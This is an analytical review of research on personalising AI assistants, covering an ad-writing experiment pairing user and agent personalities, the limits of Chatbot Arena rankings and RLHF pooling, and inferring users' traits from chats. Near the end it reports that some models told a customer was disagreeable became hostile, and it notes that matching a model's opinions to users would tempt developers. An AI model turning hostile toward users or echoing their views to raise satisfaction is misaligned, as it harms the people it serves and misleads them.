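Agents could also have improved or damaged an ad by editing it without sending a message, and message counts wouldn't show this. The explanation therefore remains possible, but the transcript analysis, which Ju and Aral call exploratory, offers almost no support for it. A proper test would randomly assign how often the agent objects and hold the rest of its behaviour constant.

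### Faint personalities and fragile p-values

The personality instructions had only a small effect on the agents' messages, with a Cohen's d of 0.12 to 0.17. This means that a random message from a high-trait agent shows more of the trait than one from a low-trait agent only about 53% to 55% of the time. Besides these instructions, the model had to take into account the task brief, the current ad, the chat history and a list of questions it answered before acting.

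This could mean that stronger personalities would have larger effects. It could equally cast doubt on the results, since such faint differences in behaviour would have to produce sizeable differences in the ads. Noise in the users' trait scores also tends to hide interactions, and the questionnaire had only two statements per trait, half as many as the Mini-IPIP.

The experiment randomized only the agent's personality. Extraverts may differ from introverts in age, occupation or experience with chatbots, and any of these differences could explain why they did worse with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral found that experience with AI changed the effect of the agent's personality on ad quality, and exploratory analyses suggested that employment status and country of origin did too. If extraversion is only correlated with the real cause, it might still help predict which agent suits someone in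 this sample, but the prediction could fail in a workplace where that correlation doesn't hold.

Ju and Aral preregistered their test of personality pairings but didn't predict which pairings would matter, and they devised the explanation about pushing back after seeing which ones did. The largest of 25 estimates also tend to overstate the true effects. They describe the experiment as a way to generate hypotheses for more focused studies.

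The estimates may also be less precise than reported. In the companion paper, and in an earlier version of the pairing paper, Ju and Aral clustered their standard errors by ad. This accounts for several people rating the same ad, but it treats the six or so ads by one person as independent, even though they share an author and an agent. If the quality of one person's ads correlates at 0.3, the standard errors should be about 1.6 times as large. If the published p-values were calculated the same way, the second and third pairings would no longer pass the correction.

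### From better ads to more clicks

The think tank wanted readers, and raters' opinions are only a proxy for readership. In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 ads from the wider experiment on X, where users saw them nearly 5 million times. They divided the ads among 400 campaigns in separate sets of postcodes so that the campaigns' audiences wouldn't overlap.

According to MIT Sloan, higher-rated text raised an ad's click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) by about 7% and cut the cost of each click by about 30 cents. The release doesn't specify how much the text had to improve to produce these effects. If the improvement was one point on the seven-point scale, the quarter-point difference for typical introverts and extraverts would change clicks by less than 2%. The cost figure is also uncertain. The October 2026 version of the companion paper links lower costs to image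 quality instead, and describes this evidence as marginal and not statistically significant.

These results connect ad quality with clicks, but they don't show that the three harmful pairings reduced clicks. The link between pairing and quality is also less certain than the link between quality and clicks. In an April 2026 version of the paper, Ju and Aral reported one direct link between pairing and clicks. Ads made by neurotic users with neurotic agents had a higher click-through rate, even among ads of equal rated quality. But that pairing wasn't among those with notable effects on quality, and the press release on the final article doesn't mention the result.

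### Publication and reception

The article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. MIT Sloan announced it on 31 August 2026, describing it as the first real evidence that personalising AI can improve business performance. Ju and Aral are more careful in the article, noting that they never tested a method of choosing an agent for someone. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, as co-founders of Pairium AI, which develops technology for personalising AI.

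The findings changed considerably before publication. MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?*, an explainer based on earlier results, reports that conscientious agents improved performance and teamwork for conscientious people and made extraverts more productive. The gain in teamwork is not among the individual effects that survived correction. An earlier version of the paper also described trade-offs between quantity and quality. For example, agreeable users made more ads with agents high in openness, but the images were worse.

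Public interest began with the first version, when the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Madmen and the AIs* (2025) treated the productivity gains from AI as unsurprising and the personality experiment as the part where "it gets wild". Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, took the published article as a warning that overly agreeable agents may harm performance by leaving questionable assumptions unchallenged. The warning may well be right, but only one of the three main results, the one for conscientious users, concerns agreeable agents, and the transcripts barely support the explanation that unchallenged assumptions cause the harm.

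No replication has appeared. The agents ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and later models may follow personality instructions more strongly or object to bad plans more often. Ju and Aral plan further experiments in sales, engineering and healthcare. The harmful pairings may differ in those fields, since even within this one task the effects on text and images did not always agree.

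## What average ratings hide about individual users

Many people choose a language model from a public ranking, which combines the votes of thousands of users into one score per model. These scores can't show whether different models suit different users. Ranking models separately for each person would take more than a few dozen votes each, because results from so few votes mostly reflect chance. The evidence is stronger that the best model varies with users' topics and ages than with their personalities, which the large datasets didn't measure.

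### How votes become one score

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The organisers combine everyone's votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βi. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) sets out the formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βi − βj))).

The rating formula predicts each vote from the difference in strength between the two models and includes nothing about the voter. Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. The organisers find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then convert them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

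Suppose one group of users prefers model A to model B 70% of the time, and another group prefers B 70% of the time. If the groups cast equal numbers of votes, A wins 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 50%, and the models tie. If the first group casts 80% of the votes, A wins 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62%, a lead of about 85 points on the Elo scale. The ranking can therefore change with the mix of voters even when each group's preferences stay the same.

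Here the tie hides a crossover, but a tie alone can't establish one, as with the near-equal averages in the study of 32 students. Very different populations produce the same 50%:

| Population | A's share of the votes | Chance that one person votes the same way twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Half pick A 70% of the time, half 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 100% |

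To tell these populations apart, researchers need several votes from the same person.

### Personal rankings for 115 users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used repeated votes to rank models separately for each user. Of the 13,383 people in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users averaged 59 different queries, and the dataset covers 20 models.

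The researchers ranked the models for each user with two methods, Bradley-Terry and Elo. In Elo, the chess rating system, every model starts at 1,000 points and the winner of each vote takes points from the loser. Upsets transfer more points. The researchers compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

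The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, and 57% of users had a Bradley-Terry correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues concluded that for most users a single global ranking is "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model.

However, both figures come from the same votes, so if users' tastes had no relation to the overall ranking, Elo should also have given a correlation near zero. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths personal preferences towards the aggregate, but each user's Elo scores started equal and used only that user's votes, so the aggregate had no influence on them. The order of the votes doesn't explain the gap either. It affects Elo but not Bradley-Terry, as *SciArena* (2025) points out, which should make Elo noisier rather than closer to the overall ranking.

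A more likely explanation is that Bradley-Terry gives unreliable estimates with so few votes. If a model has won every vote it appeared in, no finite strength fits best, because a higher one always makes that record more probable. An average model that appears three times has a one-in-four chance of winning all three or losing all three. And if no chain of votes connects two models, the data don't determine which is stronger. The Elo figure is therefore better to interpret.

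### How much of the disagreement is noise

Thirty votes, each comparing two models, contain 60 appearances, so each of 20 models appears about three times. At the average of 59 queries per user, each model appears about six times. Most users probably had fewer than 59 queries, because a few very active users (one had 380) raise the average.

Even users with identical tastes would get different rankings from so few votes. Suppose the models' true win rates are the same for every user and evenly spaced from 25% to 75%. A personal ranking would then correlate with the true order at roughly 0.46 with three appearances per model, and 0.59 with six. With win rates from 20% to 80%, the correlations would be 0.54 and 0.67. The observed 0.43 is lower than all of these, but not by much, so noise could account for most of the apparent disagreement.

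Gârbacea and colleagues tested their results with bootstrap intervals and Wilcoxon tests, but these only show whether the average correlation differs from zero. It would be more useful to compare the average with the correlation that would remain if only noise lowered it. They also report that only 43% of users had a significant Elo correlation. With 20 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so a user could easily share the general view and still have a correlation that isn't significant.

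The study reports neither of the two baselines that would help most. One is a shuffled baseline, in which researchers replace each vote with another person's vote on the same two models, then recompute the rankings. These simulated users have as many votes as the real ones but no tastes of their own. If their rankings also correlate with the overall one at 0.43, the study has found no personal preferences, whereas a correlation of 0.60 would mean that real users' preferences do differ.

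Researchers compute a split-half baseline by randomly dividing each user's votes in half, ranking the models from each half, and correlating the rankings. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses this method with survey answers and gives the standard correction. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is about 2r / (1 + r), and the square root of that is the highest correlation even a perfect prediction could reach.

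If the two halves of a typical user's votes correlated at 0.15, the reliability would be 0.26, and the user's votes could correlate with the overall ranking at no more than about 0.51. A correlation of 0.43 would then be close to the maximum. If the halves correlated at 0.60, the maximum would be 0.87, and 0.43 would indicate real disagreement with the overall ranking. This check is easy to run, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in models' replies, averaged it over 100 random splits.

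Two other studies suggest how noisy a single judgement is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged the same pair of replies twice in 75 cases and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of them. We would expect that rate if each vote matched the person's usual preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was 74% when people had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, then rated and ranked them. The two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time, although both covered the same conversations.

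### Topic, language and expertise

Even if a comparison with a shuffled baseline showed that users differ, personality would be only one possible reason. Someone who asks for code and someone who asks for poems may need different models even if they have identical personalities and would agree about every reply.

Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict users' personal rankings from their topics and writing style. They described each user by ten topic proportions and 768 measures of style, such as formality and incomplete sentences, and trained neural networks on 97 users. On the other 18 users, the average error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than the error from predicting the training users' average for everyone.

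This probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the networks' design by its performance on the same 18 users, so they had no fresh users for the final test. The baseline was also weak, because they measured absolute error, which a median minimises better than an average. Even a successful prediction wouldn't show whether style matters because it reflects someone's character or because, for instance, people write more formally when they ask about work.

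The evidence that the prompt matters is much stronger. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to train a model that predicts a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each prompt. The model had no information about the voters except what they had typed. On new votes, it improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on guessing.

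Frick and colleagues then used these predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win. Many mathematics prompts went to OpenAI's o1, and many creative ones went to an experimental version of Google's Gemini. The combined system scored 1,389 points on Chatbot Arena, against 1,364 for the best single model it could use. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 54% of the time against that model, so even a large improvement in prediction produced a modest gain for users.

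Language is another possible explanation for differences in ratings, because the same model may behave differently in different languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English. If Hindi and English speakers rate such a model differently, they may simply be rating different answers. Expertise could matter too, since someone who knows a subject will notice mistakes that a beginner misses when an answer sounds confident.

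### What raters' backgrounds explain

Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers. Several newer datasets record who the raters are, so researchers can check whether different groups disagree.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Some models' rankings varied considerably by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the US, and a small model from Mistral was seven places higher in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, so part of the regional variation may be due to chance.

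What people discussed also varied by region and age. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel. One model did well on controversial subjects but badly when people could ask about anything, while another did the reverse. People still differed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, which suggests that topic isn't the whole explanation.

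No model in PRISM suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular one had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three random others, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers conclude that a single model shouldn't be expected to satisfy a whole population. That may be true, but the 45% figure overstates how much people disagree. If people identify their favourite consistently only about 69% of the time, as in PRISM-X, even a model that everyone slightly preferred would often not be chosen.

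Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) addressed the sampling problem on a larger scale in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. For HUMAINE, a ranking run by the research-recruitment company Prolific, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. Each participant chose a topic and sent each message to two models at once. The researchers estimated each model's overall strength, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics.

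They measured disagreement by how far a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank:

| Raters grouped by | Average shift in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium had some of the largest shifts. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. However, many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate, so a tiny change in score can move one of them several places. To interpret an average shift of 2.8 places, we would want to know how much ranks vary between random groups of the same size.

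Age is also a poor proxy for individual preferences, because younger and older participants may have chosen different topics and they differed in how easily they could tell the models apart. On reasoning and task performance, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 32% of comparisons, compared with 39% for those aged 55 and over.

Comparing existing models can also hide users' disagreement, because the models may all give similar answers. Before collecting their Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, including some written to reflect opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards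 secular values and self-expression, and this range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Noise probably inflates this variation too. If the prompts were split evenly between the two kinds of value in the analysis, each person's score on either kind was based on about seven choices. If people chose at random among replies scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their final scores would have a standard deviation of 0.15, so most would fall between 0.2 and 0.8. The models' uniformity is better established, and it means that a user who wants a different kind of answer may have no way to express that by voting.

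Community Alignment should allow better tests. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and at least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts. When people disagree about identical text, differences in topic or in the models' performance can't explain the disagreement. The typical participant also held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can check whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way.

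These datasets record age, gender, ethnicity, politics and, in PRISM, people's own descriptions of their values. None of them measured the Big Five personality traits. Background is somewhat associated with preferences in these datasets, but researchers can't use them to test whether personality helps predict preferences once a user's age and the conversation topic are known.

### Training on pooled preferences

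Averaging also affects how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between replies, fit a scoring model to those choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the language model to produce high-scoring replies. The scoring model's input typically includes the prompt and the reply, but not who made the choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair of replies compared equally often, the fitted scores rank replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that people prefer it to each alternative.

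*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example in which this rule overrules a majority. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Across all five people's pairwise choices, red wins 7 comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best.

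If we remove green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding a third model to a public ranking can likewise reverse the order of two others without anyone changing their opinion of either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. In this example, two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Favouring consensus may be a good thing for a general-purpose chatbot.

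The more serious problem is that a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who are well off and find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, but it loses 80% of the votes, so a chatbot trained on those votes learns to leave it out.

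Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But pooling ranks replies correctly if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Small differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition, but it fails when a reply matters enormously to a minority.

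*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far average satisfaction under a given method can fall below the best achievable average. For RLHF, this worst-case loss grows as people choose their preferred reply more consistently. An alternative method picks replies at random from a mixture chosen so that no single reply beats it on average. When people's choices are very consistent, its worst-case loss is about half that of RLHF.

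Consistent voters make the problem worse because someone who always picks their favourite reply gives no sign of how strongly they prefer it. When voters are somewhat inconsistent, someone who barely prefers a reply picks it only slightly more than half the time, while someone who cares a lot picks it nearly every time, so the frequency of their votes partly reflects the strength of their preference.

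These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) lists a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner".

### When the average is the better guide

Despite these problems, the overall ranking is often the best guide available to an individual. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for one category of prompt takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Someone with 59 votes would need 50 to 85 times as many for a similarly stable personal ranking, and the models would be obsolete long before then.

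The best estimate usually combines the two. Suppose a model has appeared n times in one user's votes, and users' true win rates for that model vary around the average with a standard deviation of t. The weight to put on the user's own record is then approximately

n / (n + 0.25 / t²),

with the rest on the average. If t is 0.1, so that most users' true win rates are within 10 percentage points of the average, a user with six votes per model should get a weight of 6 / (6 + 25), or 19%. Their own record deserves half the weight only after 25 appearances per model, or 250 votes across 20 models. Petrova and colleagues apply the same principle to groups, pulling each group's estimates towards the average unless the data strongly support a difference.

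Average ratings also identify the best model for each user when everyone has the same best model, and sometimes nearly everyone does. In HUMAINE, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and came first on all five questions that participants answered, including communication style and trust. Young Americans were an exception, but Gemini would still have been a good recommendation for an unknown user.

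PRISM-X contains the most direct test of how much is lost by averaging users' preferences. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one version of Meta's Llama on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants, and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. Two years later, 530 of the participants compared both with the ordinary Llama without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the personal version 5.8 points above it. So about three-quarters of the personal version's improvement came from what the participants had in common. The remaining 1.5 points may underestimate the benefit of personal training, because the typical PRISM participant had provided only six conversations for training.

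### What to report besides the mean

Evaluators could keep the overall score and publish a few other figures with it:

- Who voted, and how the ranking changes when each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. HUMAINE's organisers already weight their results to match US and UK census data.
- The probability that the top model is really the best, so that readers don't treat a gap of two points as a preference.
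- How often the same person gives the same answer twice, or the split-half correlation of personal rankings. Without one of these, nobody can tell disagreement from noise.
- The chance that two randomly chosen groups prefer opposite models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates this for each pair of models in Chatbot Arena's data.
- How much users lose if everyone gets the overall winner. In the example of two equal groups, giving everyone model A means that users get the reply they prefer 50% of the time. Giving each group its favourite raises this to 70%.

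Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. A low figure therefore suggests that the average hides differences in how replies were judged. The method can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in the same people, because it treats both as hidden context.

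To find out whether personality explains some of the differences in preference that are lost in an average, evaluators would have to measure it. They could ask volunteers to complete the Mini-IPIP, then have everyone judge the same replies to the same prompts. Suppose introverts choose one of two styles 55% of the time and extraverts choose it 45% of the time. With one vote per person, evaluators would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting each group's own preference, they would need about 780 per group, a small fraction of the 23,404 participants in HUMAINE.

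## Whether to fit a model's behaviour to the user's personality

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to behave differently with introverts and extraverts, or with anxious and calm people. The case for doing this needs five premises:

1. Users would be noticeably more satisfied than if everyone got the best single style.
2. The developer can learn users' traits at an acceptable cost to their privacy.
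3. The model will behave as instructed.
4. Traits are a better guide than users' own choices or feedback.
5. Users lose nothing important, such as accurate answers.

Models follow instructions about specific behaviour fairly well, but the other premises for fitting their behaviour to a user's personality are doubtful. The gain is probably small, and letting users pick a style would probably achieve more of it than giving them a personality test.

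### How much users would gain

Take two styles, A and B, and a user whose trait score is z standard deviations above the average. On average, this user rates B higher than A by

δ + γz.

Here δ is the average user's preference for B, and γ is how much that preference grows with each standard deviation of the trait. (If γ is negative, we can reverse the trait scale.)

Without personalisation, the developer gives everyone B if δ is positive and A if it isn't. With personalisation, each user gets B only if their own δ + γz is positive. If the trait follows the normal bell curve, the average improvement over the best single style is

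gain = δΦ(δ/γ) + γφ(δ/γ) − max(δ, 0),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. The first two terms are the benefit of fitting each user compared with giving everyone A, and the last is the benefit of simply giving everyone the more popular style.

If the two styles are equally good on average, δ is zero and the gain is 0.40γ. If δ equals γ, the gain is only 0.08γ, because 84% of users prefer B anyway and most of the others don't mind it much. With a γ of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, the gains are:

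| Average lead of one style | Users who prefer the other | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.006 |

In the debate experiment by Eder and colleagues, the average user preferred the extraverted model by 0.229 points, and each additional point of user extraversion reduced this preference by 0.183. If extraversion had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which fits the estimate that 6% of people scored above the point where the preference reversed, γ was about 0.15. Fitting the model to the user's extraversion would then gain 0.004 points. By the same method, fitting the model's opinion to the user's would gain about 0.07 points, nearly 20 times as much, which would tempt a developer who optimised for satisfaction.

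The study of 32 students suggests a larger gain of 0.19 points, from an average of 3.86 to 4.05, if students of each temperament were given the model their group rated higher. But this procedure picks the higher of two noisy averages for each of four groups, so it would produce an apparent gain of about 0.1 points even if temperament made no difference and the models were equally good.

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) also found little benefit for real users in how they perceived a language model's messages. In one analysis, adding Big Five traits to the messages made no clear difference to how the same person perceived them (estimate 0.06, interval −0.08 to 0.22).

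Using several traits at once would help, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. If five unrelated traits each had a γ of 0.1, their combined γ would be √(5 × 0.1²), or 0.22, rather than 0.5. Choosing among more than two styles could also help. Even a gain of a few hundredths of a point might be worthwhile across a billion users if it had no drawbacks.

### Learning a user's traits

The simplest way to learn someone's traits is with a questionnaire, but many users won't fill one in, so researchers have tried to infer personality from what people type. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) at ETH Zurich collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* and trained a small language model to place each person in one of three classes for each Big Five trait.

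Accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 61.8%, according to Geekweek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*. If the three classes were equally common, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, only slightly less often than the worst result. The best result may also be less impressive than it looks, because if 60% of people fell in the same class, a program could reach 60% accuracy by always naming that class.

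Comparing accuracy with the baseline is therefore more informative than looking at accuracy alone. For extraversion, Cögendez and colleagues report that accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was 33%, accuracy would be 48%, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.5 between the inferred and self-reported trait. Most of their results were probably weaker, since they chose this example for the abstract and say there that the models were better than random only "in multiple cases".

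Press reports differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, lists agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism. Neuroticism is the reverse of emotional stability, so the reports differ only on agreeableness and extraversion. One ranking may be based on raw accuracy and the other on improvement over the baseline.

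Chatbots infer users' personality less accurately when they act as ordinary assistants. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared people's questionnaire scores with ChatGPT's estimates of their traits after they had talked to it. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot tried to draw out their personality, 0.25 when it chatted like an acquaintance and 0.13 when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

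Errors in the trait shrink the gain. If the inferred trait has a correlation of r with the real one, the developer can use only rγ of the preference, which replaces γ in the formula. Assuming again that γ is 0.2, the gains in points are:

| How the developer learns the trait | Styles equally good on average | One style ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement (r = 1) | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Chatbot that probes for personality (0.44) | 0.035 | 0.006 |
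| Casual conversation (0.25) | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Ordinary assistant (0.13) | 0.010 | under 0.0001 |

When one style is more popular overall, a weak estimate of a user's trait is almost useless, because it rarely justifies giving that user the less popular style.

Those correlations come from 2024, and newer models may do better. But Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three later models on 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences and still stressed the models' limitations. Longer histories help, as Desmarais reports of the ETH study, but this means inference works best for users who have already had many chances to show which style they like.

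Fitting a model's behaviour to the user's personality also requires the developer to analyse private conversations. The ETH researchers consider the risk to any one person small, but warn that someone with personality data on millions of people could use it for large-scale manipulation, such as political propaganda. According to RBC-Ukraine, they want software on the user's device to remove excess personal information before a message reaches the AI company.

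Such filtering would only partly protect people. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar details, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 to infer users' demographics from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

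The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took half of the women for men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. This study didn't test personality, but if trait inference has similar biases, some groups would consistently get a badly fitted model.

Chatbots already store information about their users. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, from 65 people. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological characteristics. For example, when one person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana.

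Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) treats this as profiling, but a note about someone's taste in music is very different from a Big Five score. OpenAI replaced the memory system in January 2026, after the researchers had gathered their data. Users can also turn memory off.

### Getting the model to behave as intended

A personality questionnaire is a poor way to check whether a model instructed to be reserved will be reserved in conversation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers to questions about their own behaviour with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation was 0.09. The people's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of language models that judged the same behaviour,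 so they were not just noise.

The result is especially clear for caution. People and the judging models largely agreed about which models were cautious (0.63), but the models' descriptions of their own caution had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings. Self-descriptions of verbosity matched people's ratings somewhat better (0.40), but the confidence interval included zero, and models that described themselves as wordy didn't reliably write more words (0.12).

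Contreras tested models without personality instructions, so this doesn't show that such instructions fail. According to Gates Cambridge, a scholarship programme at the University of Cambridge, the prompts that shaped models' personalities in the 18-model study also changed how the models did some tasks. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, argue that models' test answers fully meet none of six defining characteristics of human personality. They may be right, but a developer only needs the model to act differently in ways that users notice.

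Some traits are hard to notice in practical conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) instructed language models to play customers who each had one strong trait and were booking a hotel or restaurant through an AI assistant. On a Big Five questionnaire, the instructed models scored an average of 4.89 out of 5 in the intended direction. Two other language models read the conversations, named the customer's three most evident traits and rated how visible each was. On a scale from 0 to 5, extraversion averaged 4.92 and neuroticism 4.94, but introversion averaged 1.04 and low openness 0.08.

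The introverted customers did behave differently, writing seven or eight words per turn while customers with most other traits wrote 12 to 37. But anyone who just wants to book a table may write that briefly, so the judges usually described these customers as emotionally stable or agreeable rather than introverted. An assistant would have the same difficulty recognising a real introvert.

Instructions work better when they specify behaviour. In the Amazon study *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026) gave a coding assistant based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet two sets of detailed instructions. A cautious version, high in conscientiousness, was told to check its work thoroughly and warn of risks. A bolder version, high in openness and extraversion, was told to suggest alternatives and proceed confidently. The cautious version expressed uncertainty 6.8 times on average, compared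 with 2.7 for the bolder one.

Developers who used the assistants rated the cautious version's attention to risk at 4.1 out of 5, against 2.1 for the version without personality instructions. They didn't reliably notice differences in how proactive or collaborative the versions were. Still, these effects are far stronger than those of the personalities in Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, which suggests that people building assistants should translate "conscientious" into specific actions before expecting users to see a difference.

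### Personality labels, visible cues and free choice

If an assistant can respond to what a user does, it may not need to know their personality. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues tested this with 9,000 simulated bookings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version of the assistant received no information about personality, another received a label and description of the customer's trait, and a third had to adapt to the personality the customer revealed in the conversation.

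The judging models then compared pairs of conversations and chose the assistant that the customer would probably find more satisfying. Each cell gives the percentage of wins for the first version and then the second, with ties making up the rest:

| Customer's trait | Label v. no information | Cues v. no information | Cues v. label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 82 / 17 | 59 / 39 | 29 / 69 |
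| Extraversion | 73 / 26 | 60 / 36 | 40 / 57 |
| Introversion | 38 / 55 | 62 / 30 | 68 / 26 |
| Disagreeableness | 32 / 68 | 55 / 44 | 77 / 23 |
| Average of all ten | 57 / 39 | 60 / 35 | 52 / 43 |

The label helped most when the customer's trait was easy to see. Across the ten traits, the label's advantage over no information had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the trait's visibility, compared with 0.13 for the version that used cues. The label made things worse for introverts, who gave the assistant little to respond to.

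Labels failed most badly with disagreeable customers. When Qwen3 and Gemini were told that a customer was disagreeable, they became hostile too. GPT-4o didn't make this mistake, so better models may avoid it. The failure with disagreeable customers accounts for much of the overall advantage of cues over labels. Without those customers, the advantage falls from nine percentage points to about four, and labels did better than cues for four of the other nine traits.

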